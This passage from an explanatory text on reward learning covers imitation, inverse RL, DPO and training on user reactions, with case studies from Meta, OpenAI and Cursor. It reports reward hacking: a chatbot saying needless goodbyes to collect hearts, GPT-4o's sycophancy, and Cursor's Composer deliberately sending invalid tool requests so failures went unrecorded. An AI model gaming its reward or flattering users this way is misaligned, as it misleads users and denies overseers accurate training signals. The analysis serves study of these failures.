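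*Causal confusion* is the mistake a system makes when it copies an expert by relying on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it. Ruth might switch her phone to silent whenever she sets aside an hour for quiet work. A successor trained on her calendar and phone settings could learn to keep an hour free when the phone is silent. Once it managed the calendar, it would wait for the phone to go silent, which used to happen after Ruth had decided to set aside the hour.

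Testing the copy on more of the expert's data won't reveal the problem, because the light and the braking go together in that data too. When de Haan and colleagues added the player's previous action to the screen of the video game Pong, the copy predicted the expert's moves better but played worse. In another group's experiment that they cite, which used simulated driving in *Grand Theft Auto V*, a copy given the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one without it, but drove little more than half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

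Their remedy is to train one network to act under every possible choice of which inputs to ignore. With ten inputs there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ choices, each giving a different version of the network. The developer then asks the expert about the situations where these versions disagree most. This took far fewer questions than DAgger. The developer can also let the versions act and keep those that do best, but a developer who chose copying may have no way to score them.

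*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with imitators that see their own history and learn to repeat their last action. Causal confusion was still a problem in 2025, and *GABRIL* (2025) tries to reduce it by using records of where human experts look.

A system that infers a reward can learn the wrong cause, just as one that copies behaviour can. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a study of three robot tasks in which reward models made this error even when trained on large numbers of human-style comparisons. Demonstrations from people who were trying to teach made learning more efficient, but every way of collecting preferences was prone to the same error.

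### Copying Ruth or copying her assistant

A successor could copy Ruth's own behaviour from the log, such as the meetings she arranges herself. It could also copy the assistant's behaviour, though usually only the proposals she accepted.

A model that copies people also copies their errors. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that a coding assistant should know common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but shouldn't make them itself. Similarly, if half of all people believe a misconception, a model shouldn't assert it half the time.

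Copying accepted proposals filters out some errors, but everything that remains came from the first system. In the simplest case, the successor's policy is the old policy reweighted by how often people accept each option:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, P(\text{accept} \mid x, y).$$

Suppose the assistant offers nine o'clock 60% of the time, eleven o'clock 30%, and otherwise times that Ruth always refuses. She accepts nine o'clock 20% of the time and eleven o'clock 80%. One-third of the accepted proposals are then for nine o'clock and two-thirds for eleven. A successor that copies these will offer nine o'clock a third of the time, although Ruth usually refuses it, because the first system offered it so often. If three o'clock is her favourite and the assistant never offered it, filtering can't add it. A neural network may generalise beyond its examples,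 as Corrêa and colleagues' planning models did, so this limit isn't absolute, but nothing in the log favours three o'clock.

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, ran into the same limit. They had a language model write 16 answers to each request and used a learned reward to pick one. Another model judged the picked answer better than a randomly chosen alternative only 58% of the time, excluding ties. The 16 answers were often similar, which Wiliński and colleagues think is a likely reason for the small gain.

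In the paper's main experiments, the demonstrations were written by GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, although the title refers to humans. Training a successor on one model's text is convenient and often works well, but the successor then learns that model's habits, sometimes including traits that readers can't see in the text.

### Rewards that survive a change of surroundings

A copy of Ruth's habits doesn't cover a calendar she has never had, but a more capable successor can still use a reward to choose among new options. This works only if the reward describes Ruth's goal rather than her usual way of reaching it. Potential shaping makes the two hard to tell apart. The reward for making slides fitted everything Ruth did in her own office and failed only in Singapore, where slides never led to contracts.

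Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to separate the goal from the means. They train two networks against each other. A *discriminator* learns to tell the expert's actions from the successor's, while the successor learns to make them harder to tell apart. The discriminator's estimate that an action came from the expert is

$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s),$$

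where $s'$ is the next situation. The function $h$ absorbs the shaping, and the developer discards it. The function $g$, which depends only on the current situation, is the recovered reward.

Without this split, training ends with $f = \ln \pi_E(a \mid s)$, which is high for whatever the expert would have done, so a successor that maximises it is mostly copying the expert. With the split, Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant. The proof assumes that the true reward depends only on the situation, that actions have predictable results, and that the situations are sufficiently connected.

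They tested this by learning a reward in one simulated environment and training a new policy on it in another. In a maze, they moved the wall to block the old path, and only the policy trained on a reward that depended solely on the situation consistently reached the goal. They also disabled two legs of a four-legged robot that had learned to run. The copied policy scored −58.8 and didn't move forward. A policy trained on the recovered reward turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130.3. Training on the true reward gave 315.5, so the recovered reward was useful but far from perfect.

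The experts in these tests were programs already trained on the true reward and were much more consistent than Ruth. The robot also became less capable, so its results are little evidence about a more capable successor.

When the environment stayed the same, inferring a reward gave about the same results as a method that only copied behaviour. Making the reward depend only on situations, not actions, sometimes made results worse. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, it lowered the score from 1,840 to 892. People's values also concern actions. Ruth would mind if the successor lied to a supplier to get her a slot, even if the resulting calendar was the one she wanted.

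### A policy that serves as its own reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, seems to remove the choice between copying and inferring a reward. It trains the successor on people's comparisons in a single step, much like supervised fine-tuning, and uses the successor's own probabilities as the reward model.

The derivation starts from the usual aim of training on human feedback, which is to earn a high reward without moving too far from an existing model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

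$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the old one's, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. This is a different $\beta$ from the one that measures how reliably people choose. The best policy has an exact form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

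$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and calculating it would mean adding up every possible answer. But solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x),$$

and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same request, so $Z(x)$ cancels. If people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the developer can adjust the policy directly to minimise

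$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

averaged over all the comparisons, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and training has raised the preferred answer's probability from 2% to 3% and lowered the other's from 4% to 2%. The ratios are 1.5 and 0.5, so the reward gap is $\ln 3$, and the model predicts that 75% of people will prefer the first answer. The next update from this pair has a weight of 0.25. If the model had ranked the other answer higher by the same margin, the weight would be 0.75. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model produce degenerate text.

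In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding short conversations, and was much simpler to run. It still relies on the same theory of how people choose, so if 70% of users prefer flattery, DPO learns the same reward gap of 0.85 that a separate reward model would.

The first system also has a lasting influence on its successor. People usually compare answers that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ wrote, and the best policy is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with its answers reweighted, as when a successor copies accepted proposals. Reweighting can't introduce an answer that had zero probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. As training goes on, the successor's answers also drift away from the ones people compared. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) describes online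 variants of DPO that address this drift by generating fresh answers during training. DAgger does something similar for copied actions.

### Two reward models trained on the same comparisons

Since DPO turns a language model into a reward model, a developer might use a DPO-trained model to judge answers from the next system. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared this *implicit* reward model with the ordinary *explicit* kind. They trained both from the same language model, on the same comparisons, with the same loss. The only difference was how they calculated the score:

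$$r_{\text{explicit}} = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle, \qquad r_{\text{implicit}} = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $h_{x,y}$ is the network's internal representation of the request and answer, a list of numbers, and $u$ is a learned list of weights. The explicit score depends on that representation, while the implicit score depends on the probability of the exact words.

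In a small test, explicit and implicit models were trained to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed, using four answers of each type. Both kinds of model learned to rank these answers perfectly. When the answers were paraphrased, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had taught the implicit models to prefer disagreement when the wording was new.

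The larger tests used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often each kind of reward model ranked a pair correctly.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Similar data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
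| Maths | Maths answers in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Razin and colleagues explain the weakness by the effect of a single training step. Because the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to 1, making "Yes" more likely at the start of an answer can make "Sure" less likely, even though they mean the same thing. An explicit model avoids this because "Yes" and "Sure" have similar internal representations, so their scores tend to rise together. In a simplified case with one-word answers and fixed internal representations, they prove that an implicit model's accuracy stays at exactly 50% on words that were not in its training data.

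They also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. The test used Hamiltonian cycles, round trips through a network that visit every point once, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model recognised correct cycles 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit one, but never produced a correct one. It could recognise cycles it couldn't produce because its reward depends on how much an answer's probability has changed. Tripling the probability of a one-in-a-trillion answer raises the reward by $\beta \ln 3$, but the model will still almost never give that answer.

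A new system usually words its answers differently from the old one, so a developer choosing a reward model to judge the successor's answers has good reason to prefer an explicit one, though not in every case. The implicit models trained on general chat did ten percentage points better on maths and code, which Razin and colleagues don't fully explain. They measured how well the models rank answers, not how well a DPO-trained successor behaves. They do suggest that relying on exact wording may be one reason DPO sometimes does worse than training with a separate reward model.

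### Learning a reward from good answers alone

Developers often have good examples but no comparisons. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a 2026 survey, describes a simple way to make comparisons by treating each example as the preferred answer and the model's own attempt as the rejected one. When the examples were high quality, this improved both the reward model and the policy.

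The reward model may learn to recognise who wrote an answer instead of how good it is. If Ruth never uses exclamation marks and her assistant always does, removing them is the easiest way to raise the score. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed their training data to prevent this. They counted the model's own reasoning as good when its final answer matched the expert's, and they added expert reasoning with deliberate errors to the bad examples, so that both groups contained both styles of writing.

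The learned reward produced better policies than supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and task, counting only the best version of the reward for each. On school maths problems, one model's score rose from 70.1% to 85.8%. The same reward also helped to pick the best of several attempts and to find where the reasoning first went wrong. But matching the expert's final answer is a useful test only when there is one right answer, and Ruth's log has few such cases.

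Wiliński and colleagues study less clear-cut tasks. Their discriminator uses only eight features of an answer, including its length, its topics, and another model's ratings of how helpful and harmless it is. They trained a small language model to copy 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children, and had another model compare its answers with the original model's. Excluding ties, the trained model won 79.0% of comparisons. Further training on the inferred reward raised this to 85.8%, compared with 82.0% for DPO, though the margins of error for those two figures overlap. Training the original model on the reward alone reached only 72.1%, so with this many demonstrations the reward worked best when added to copying.

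One comparison supports inferring a reward from the examples. When Wiliński and colleagues simply told the copied model to maximise its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, its win rate fell to 73.8%. The demonstrations contained information about how to balance helpfulness and harmlessness that was missing from the ratings alone.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines an automatic check of whether an answer is correct with a discriminator trained on human demonstrations. The combination kept the gains in accuracy while making answers more varied and reducing reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward. But the training was hard to keep stable, and the results depended heavily on which features the discriminator was given.

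Choosing those features is another judgement about what matters, so it helps if people can inspect the result. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the reward as computer code and revise it until it explains the expert's behaviour. They tested it on simulated robots, simple instruction-following and phone tasks, which have much clearer goals than Ruth's working week. But if such a program gave a point for every refused morning, Ruth could read that line and tell the developer about the school run.

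## Training an assistant on its users' reactions

A developer can train an assistant on its users' reactions to its answers. The developer chooses one kind of reaction as a sign of satisfaction, fits a reward model that predicts it, and trains the next version of the assistant to earn high predictions. Before releasing that version to everyone, the developer runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a random sample of users and comparing their reactions with those of users who still have the old one.

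Every signal in the log has an obvious reading and some less obvious ones.

| What the user does | The usual reading | What else it can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The answer was good or bad | The user enjoyed being agreed with, or resented a correct refusal |
| Adds a heart | The answer delighted the user | The user is saying goodbye |
| Rephrases the request | The answer missed the point | The first request was unclear, or the user has had a new idea |
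| Edits the answer | The changed part was wrong | The user is adapting a good draft to another purpose |
| Asks for another attempt | The first attempt failed | The user wants several versions to choose from |
| Leaves | The user gave up | The answer settled the matter |

Leaving is probably the hardest reaction to interpret, because a user may leave after either a perfect answer or a useless one. If the assistant suggests a slot and Ruth closes the window, she may be satisfied, or she may be about to phone the supplier herself.

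A developer who wants a label for every reply also has to decide how to label replies that users don't react to. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a code editor plugin that suggests how to complete a line. The plugin records an acceptance if the programmer presses Tab and a rejection if ten seconds pass without it, so a good suggestion is recorded as rejected if the programmer spends eleven seconds reading it.

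Logs rarely contain comparisons either. The Bradley–Terry model needs two answers to the same request, and a user normally sees one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested how much this matters by taking a public set of paired answers, discarding one answer from each pair at random, and labelling the rest good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the full pairs. This suggests that missing comparisons do little harm, but every answer in the test had a label, and nearly all answers in a real log have none.

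### Who reacts, and to what

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two problems with learning from such logs. First, the logs contain no reliable negative examples. A user who copies an answer probably found it useful, but one who doesn't may have read it and learned what she needed. Second, some replies attract reactions more easily than others. People often copy a good answer to a factual question, but they rarely copy anything from a casual conversation, even one they enjoy.

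In their notation, a recorded reaction is a product:

$$Y = Y^{*} \cdot T.$$

$Y^{*}$ is 1 if the reply satisfied the user and 0 if it didn't. $T$ is 1 if the user is inclined to react and 0 otherwise. The log contains only $Y$, which is 1 when $Y^{*}$ and $T$ are both 1.

Suppose 60% of users like an assistant's replies, both mid-chat and at the end. Of the satisfied users, 1% add a heart to a closing reply and 0.1% to a mid-chat reply. Closing replies then get hearts $0.6 \times 0.01 = 0.6\%$ of the time, and mid-chat replies $0.6 \times 0.001 = 0.06\%$ of the time. A reward model fitted to the hearts will rate closing replies ten times as likely to please, although users like both equally. The error is large enough to hide real differences in quality. If 90% of users liked the mid-chat replies and only 20% liked the closing ones, closing replies would still get hearts more than twice as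 often.

Including the replies that got no heart doesn't correct this. In the example, 994 of 1,000 closing replies get no heart, but 594 of those pleased the user. A developer who treats a missing heart as dislike mislabels all 594.

### Separating satisfaction from willingness to react

The method that Wang and colleagues propose, ImplicitRM, trains two networks together. One estimates $p$, the probability that a reply satisfied the user. The other estimates $t$, the probability that the user was inclined to react. When someone reacts, the method counts the reply as satisfying. When nobody reacts, it works out how likely it is that the user was satisfied anyway:

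$$P(\text{satisfied} \mid \text{no reaction}) = \frac{p\,(1-t)}{1-pt}.$$

Suppose 60% of users are satisfied with factual answers, and half of the satisfied users copy them. If a user doesn't copy a factual answer, the probability that it satisfied her falls from 60% to $0.3/0.7$, or about 43%. In casual conversation, perhaps 1% of satisfied users copy anything, so not copying is very weak evidence of dissatisfaction, and the probability falls only from 60% to 59.8%. ImplicitRM uses these probabilities as labels, so it treats the uncopied factual answer as 43% satisfying and 57% unsatisfying. It then updates both networks, recalculates the labels and repeats the process.

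Wang and colleagues prove that this training objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the objective they would use if they could see everyone's satisfaction. The proof assumes that the estimated probabilities are correct. This is a strong assumption, because the log records only how often people react, which is $pt$. A reaction rate of 0.6% fits 60% satisfaction and 1% willingness to react, but it fits 6% satisfaction and 10% willingness equally well. The formulas also treat $p$ and $t$ identically, so switching the roles of the two networks would not change how well they fit the log. The method therefore needs information besides the reactions to determine which network measures satisfaction.

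The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. The researchers took three public datasets of rated answers and simulated users who reacted to only some of the answers they liked. They then trained reward models on these reactions and compared the models' predictions with the original ratings. The table gives $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

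| Dataset | Silence treated as dislike | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Removing either half of the correction made the results worse. On PKU-SafeRLHF, $R^2$ fell from 0.79 to 0.68 without one half and to 0.65 without the other. The researchers also used the reward models to train a small language model, Qwen2.5 7B, to avoid harmful answers. It scored 0.93 on HarmBench, a safety test marked by another model, when trained with ImplicitRM, and 0.84 when trained with a reward model that treated silence as dislike.

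Most of the improvement over the simplest method comes from accounting for missing reactions at all, since the best rival methods do nearly as well. The simulated users also reacted much more often than real ones. Even the least responsive reacted to 10% of the answers they liked. On Meta's chatbot, only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart, so if people like 60% of replies, they react to roughly one in 600 of those they like.

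ImplicitRM assumes that every observed reaction shows real approval. Wang and colleagues mention accidental clicks as an exception. Flattery is a harder case, because a user who gives a thumbs-up to a flattering answer really is satisfied. A method that recovered satisfaction perfectly would still pass a preference for flattery on to the successor.

### Learning from complaints

A complaint is easier to interpret than silence. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 88,920 ChatGPT conversations that GPT-4 had labelled, of which about 12% showed dissatisfaction and 5% showed satisfaction. A developer therefore has more complaints than compliments to learn from. The figures don't show that users were unhappy more often than happy, since satisfied users have little reason to write again.

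Suppose Ruth asks for a summary, gets two pages and replies that it is too long. DRIFT keeps the two pages as a rejected answer. It gives the current model the whole conversation, including the complaint, and asks for a better summary. The new summary becomes the preferred answer, and the developer trains the model on the pair with DPO. In the next round, the updated model writes new preferred answers, while the rejected ones stay the same.

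After two rounds of DRIFT, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, rose from 48.7 to 51.7. SPIN, which instead keeps the replies that satisfied users as fixed preferred answers, lowered the score to 37.9. In a longer run, DRIFT reached 52.5 in the fourth round and slipped to 51.2 in the fifth. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers in pairs, the win rate rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. After correcting for answer length, it rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%, so some of the improvement may have come from writing longer answers.

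DRIFT doesn't check whether the new answer is better than the one the user disliked. The paper's proof that training helps assumes that the new answer is better by some margin in a reasonable share of cases. Two of the paper's results raise doubts about how much the complaints contributed. When the model wrote its new answers without seeing the complaint, DRIFT did nearly as well. When the researchers replaced the complaints with answers that GPT-4 had scored, a 14-billion-parameter model did slightly better on WildBench, at 59.3 compared with 58.4. Perhaps the method works mainly by pushing a model away from weaker answers, wherever they come from. The benchmarks can't show whether the people who complained would have been happier with the new answers.

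Some people complain about correct answers, including refusals. The researchers therefore tested whether DRIFT had made the models easier to trick into giving harmful answers or more likely to produce toxic ones, and found no increase in either.

*UPSHIFT* uses requests for revision in another way. It keeps each user's record separate and trains no successor, but changes the internal activity of a fixed model while it answers. For every past session $s$, it compares the model's internal representation $h$ of the first reply with its representation of a reply written after feedback, and averages the differences over $S$ sessions:

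$$v = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big(h_s^{\text{after}} - h_s^{\text{before}}\big).$$

When the same user asks something new, the method adds $\alpha v$ to the model's activity at one layer, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. To see why averaging might help, suppose only two numbers in the representation matter, one for length and one for formality. In three sessions, Ruth's feedback changes them by $(-2, 1)$, $(-3, -1)$ and $(-1, 0)$. The average is $(-2, 0)$. It preserves her wish for shorter answers, while the changes in formality, which depended on the task, cancel out.

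The researchers tested this on 40 simulated users built from public LinkedIn profiles. Each user had 60 conversations with the assistant, and another model, which could see the user's profile, judged answers on ten new topics. With the best settings, an 8-billion-parameter model's rating rose from 1364 to 1605 on the Elo scale used in chess, a gap that corresponds to winning about 80% of direct comparisons. Reversing the direction of $v$ made the answers much worse.

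When the researchers used a different user's $v$, the rating fell by only 32 to 72 points. This control covered five of the 40 users, but it suggests much of the improvement came from changes that most of the simulated users wanted. The profiles included jobs and biographies but no opinions about how an assistant should write, so a language model invented the preferences that UPSHIFT then recovered. The researchers warn that real users may prefer flattery or false confidence, and that developers shouldn't serve such preferences unconditionally.

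### Hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues at Meta used real reactions for training. Users of the Meta AI chatbot could press and hold a reply to add a heart. The team chose hearts partly because there were enough of them and their meaning seemed clear. Hearts were also correlated with users staying active. Users who hearted a ten-percentage-point larger share of replies on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This doesn't show that earning hearts makes people stay, because people who already like a product probably both give more hearts and come back more often.

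The reward model was a version of Llama 3, Meta's language model, with 8 billion parameters. It learned from a million examples, of which 100,000 had hearts. Users normally give a heart to about one reply in 1,000, so it would take about 100 million replies to collect that many. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time.

The reward model also predicted the results of live tests very well. The team used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the average scores with the change in hearts that each version had produced among real users. The correlation was 0.95. But nobody had trained those ten versions to get hearts. The result shows that the reward model can rank assistants that aren't being trained to score highly, which is easier than guiding the training of one that is.

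The team then trained three versions of a larger model. All of them had a weight of 0.7 on a reward for helpfulness and 0.3 on a reward for safety, both based on expert judgements. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | Hearts weight 0 | Hearts weight 0.1 | Hearts weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
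| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals in tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A gain of 28% means about 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000. The smaller gain is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 19%, and that range is probably too narrow because it treats every prompt as independent, although one enthusiastic user can give many hearts.

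Han and colleagues say that helpfulness and safety were maintained, but their figures show losses in both. They report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the middle version and 16% in the last. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. Under the Bradley–Terry model, with $\beta = 1$, an average gap of 0.25 would mean that the expert judges prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time. This loss is modest, but Han and colleagues judged that the middle version, which lost less helpfulness, struck a healthy balance.

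The reward model also gave low scores to some correct refusals, since people seldom send a heart after being refused. The team filtered such cases out of the training data, which helped only slightly, and then relied on the safety reward to balance them. The reward model was also bad at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone.

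The version with the highest weight on heart reactions learned to say goodbye to users who weren't leaving. When one user typed gibberish several times, the assistant answered each message with "Bye!" and wished the user a fantastic day. People often give a heart as they close a chat, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as an average message to have one. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

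The assistant had found a way to raise $T$ instead of $Y^{*}$. It could earn more hearts by pleasing more people or by bringing people to the point in a conversation where they tend to react, and the reward was the same either way. The successor can therefore exploit the difference in who reacts, which starts as a flaw in the data.

But the needless goodbyes explain only a small part of the extra hearts. If a message with "bye" gets twice the usual number of hearts, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% adds about 2% to the total, which rose by 28%. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, which the team noticed both with software and by reading the replies. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. A reader can see that a pointless goodbye is a mistake, but it's much harder to tell whether a lonely person is better off with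 a more cheerful chatbot, and the number of hearts doesn't measure that.

Han and colleagues limited the problem by choosing a lower weight. They suggest counting the hearts only when an answer already scores well for helpfulness. A goodbye would then earn a reward when the user is leaving, but not in reply to gibberish. This should work for errors that the helpfulness judges can recognise, but it would not reduce flattery that the judges also like.

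### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with people at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called it "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, 2025).

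The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people gave ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI had good reason to expect this to help, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in tone. No one had asked them to look for sycophancy, and the release process included no test for it. OpenAI had to choose between the test results and the testers' impressions, and it released the model.

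The A/B test could hardly have revealed a problem with the training signal, because both measured whether people liked the answers. A model that had learned to please people was bound to do well in the test, and only the testers applied a different standard.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

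OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes in the update may have contributed to the flattery once they were combined, though each had looked beneficial in separate tests. Besides adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the update changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it more recent data. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and three changes add 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1 to the flattering answer's score. No single change or pair is enough to reverse the order, so a team that tested the changes one at a time would find nothing wrong. All three together add 0.45, and the model starts to flatter.

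OpenAI also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings before April. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes them as a normal part of how it teaches models to follow its guidelines. Some of the trouble came before April too. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes emails that Altman and other executives received in March from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. So the episode is good evidence that training and testing on users' approval can let sycophancy through, but weaker evidence about how much of it the added thumbs signal caused.

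The newspaper's account of the decision is harsher than the company's. The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes its finding that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns but lost the argument when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder, summarising the same investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of success.

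OpenAI said at first that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback, and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Han and colleagues likewise suggest exploring retention, a long-term measure of whether people return, as a signal. Long-term measures remove some errors, such as mistaking a heart that only meant goodbye for approval. But someone may return because the assistant is useful or because it tells her what she wants to hear, and retention doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

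OpenAI also made changes that don't depend on users' approval. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release even when A/B tests looked good.

### What developers did next

OpenAI trained its next main model, GPT-5, directly against sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, where lower is better. Training a model to lower a score usually lowers it, so the evidence from real conversations is more useful. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

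Anthropic, the developer of Claude, seems to have made similar progress. According to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018 — Assessment* (2026), a check of company claims published on a personal website, Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1. All these figures come from the developers and concern models released in 2025, so they don't show how later models behave. But they make it hard to argue that training on human feedback inevitably causes sycophancy.

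Users' reactions can also push a model in the opposite direction. After people complained that GPT-5 felt too formal, OpenAI made it warmer, with small touches such as "Good question". The company reported that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, in a notice that a user quotes in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. The same user complained that "Great question!" was now appearing where it hadn't before. By GPT-5.1, OpenAI had also added tests for unhealthy emotional reliance to its safety review before release.

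Developers still train on users' reactions. OpenAI continuously trained GPT-5's router, which chose the model to answer each request, on signals such as users switching models by hand. In 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described how Cursor, which makes a code editor, collects users' responses to its coding model, Composer, turns them into rewards, retrains the model, and checks the result on a set of tests. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.3% more often, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied messages.

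With the short cycle, users are nearly always reacting to the version that the company is training. Jackson and colleagues think older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. But the short cycle also leaves less time to notice slow problems. OpenAI needed about two days of full use to see that its update had gone wrong, and Cursor could release nine more versions in that time.

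Composer found two ways to avoid bad scores. The company originally left invalid tool requests, such as a faulty request to open a file, out of the training data. Composer learned to make invalid requests on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, so that the failure wouldn't count. The company fixed this by treating invalid requests as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Asking is often the right thing to do, but the reward never favoured going back to editing. The share of replies with edits fell sharply until the company changed the reward.

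Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye at moments when reactions were more likely, and Composer learned to avoid having its failures recorded. Both systems changed which of their actions received a score. ImplicitRM uses a finished log to estimate how willing people are to react. A successor trained on its output could change that willingness again, so the developer would have to keep re-estimating it.

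Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulation because they are trying to get something done, and that every trick Composer finds is in effect a bug report. That is fair for tricks that annoy people or show up in a chart. But the argument depends on the reward capturing what users want. This is easier with code because programmers have a practical reason to remove edits that don't work, though that doesn't help when an edit has a security flaw they haven't noticed. Jackson and colleagues also expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as assistants take on jobs that last for hours, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. How much clearer it becomes will depend on how much of the work users check.

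## What happens when a successor is optimised against a learned reward

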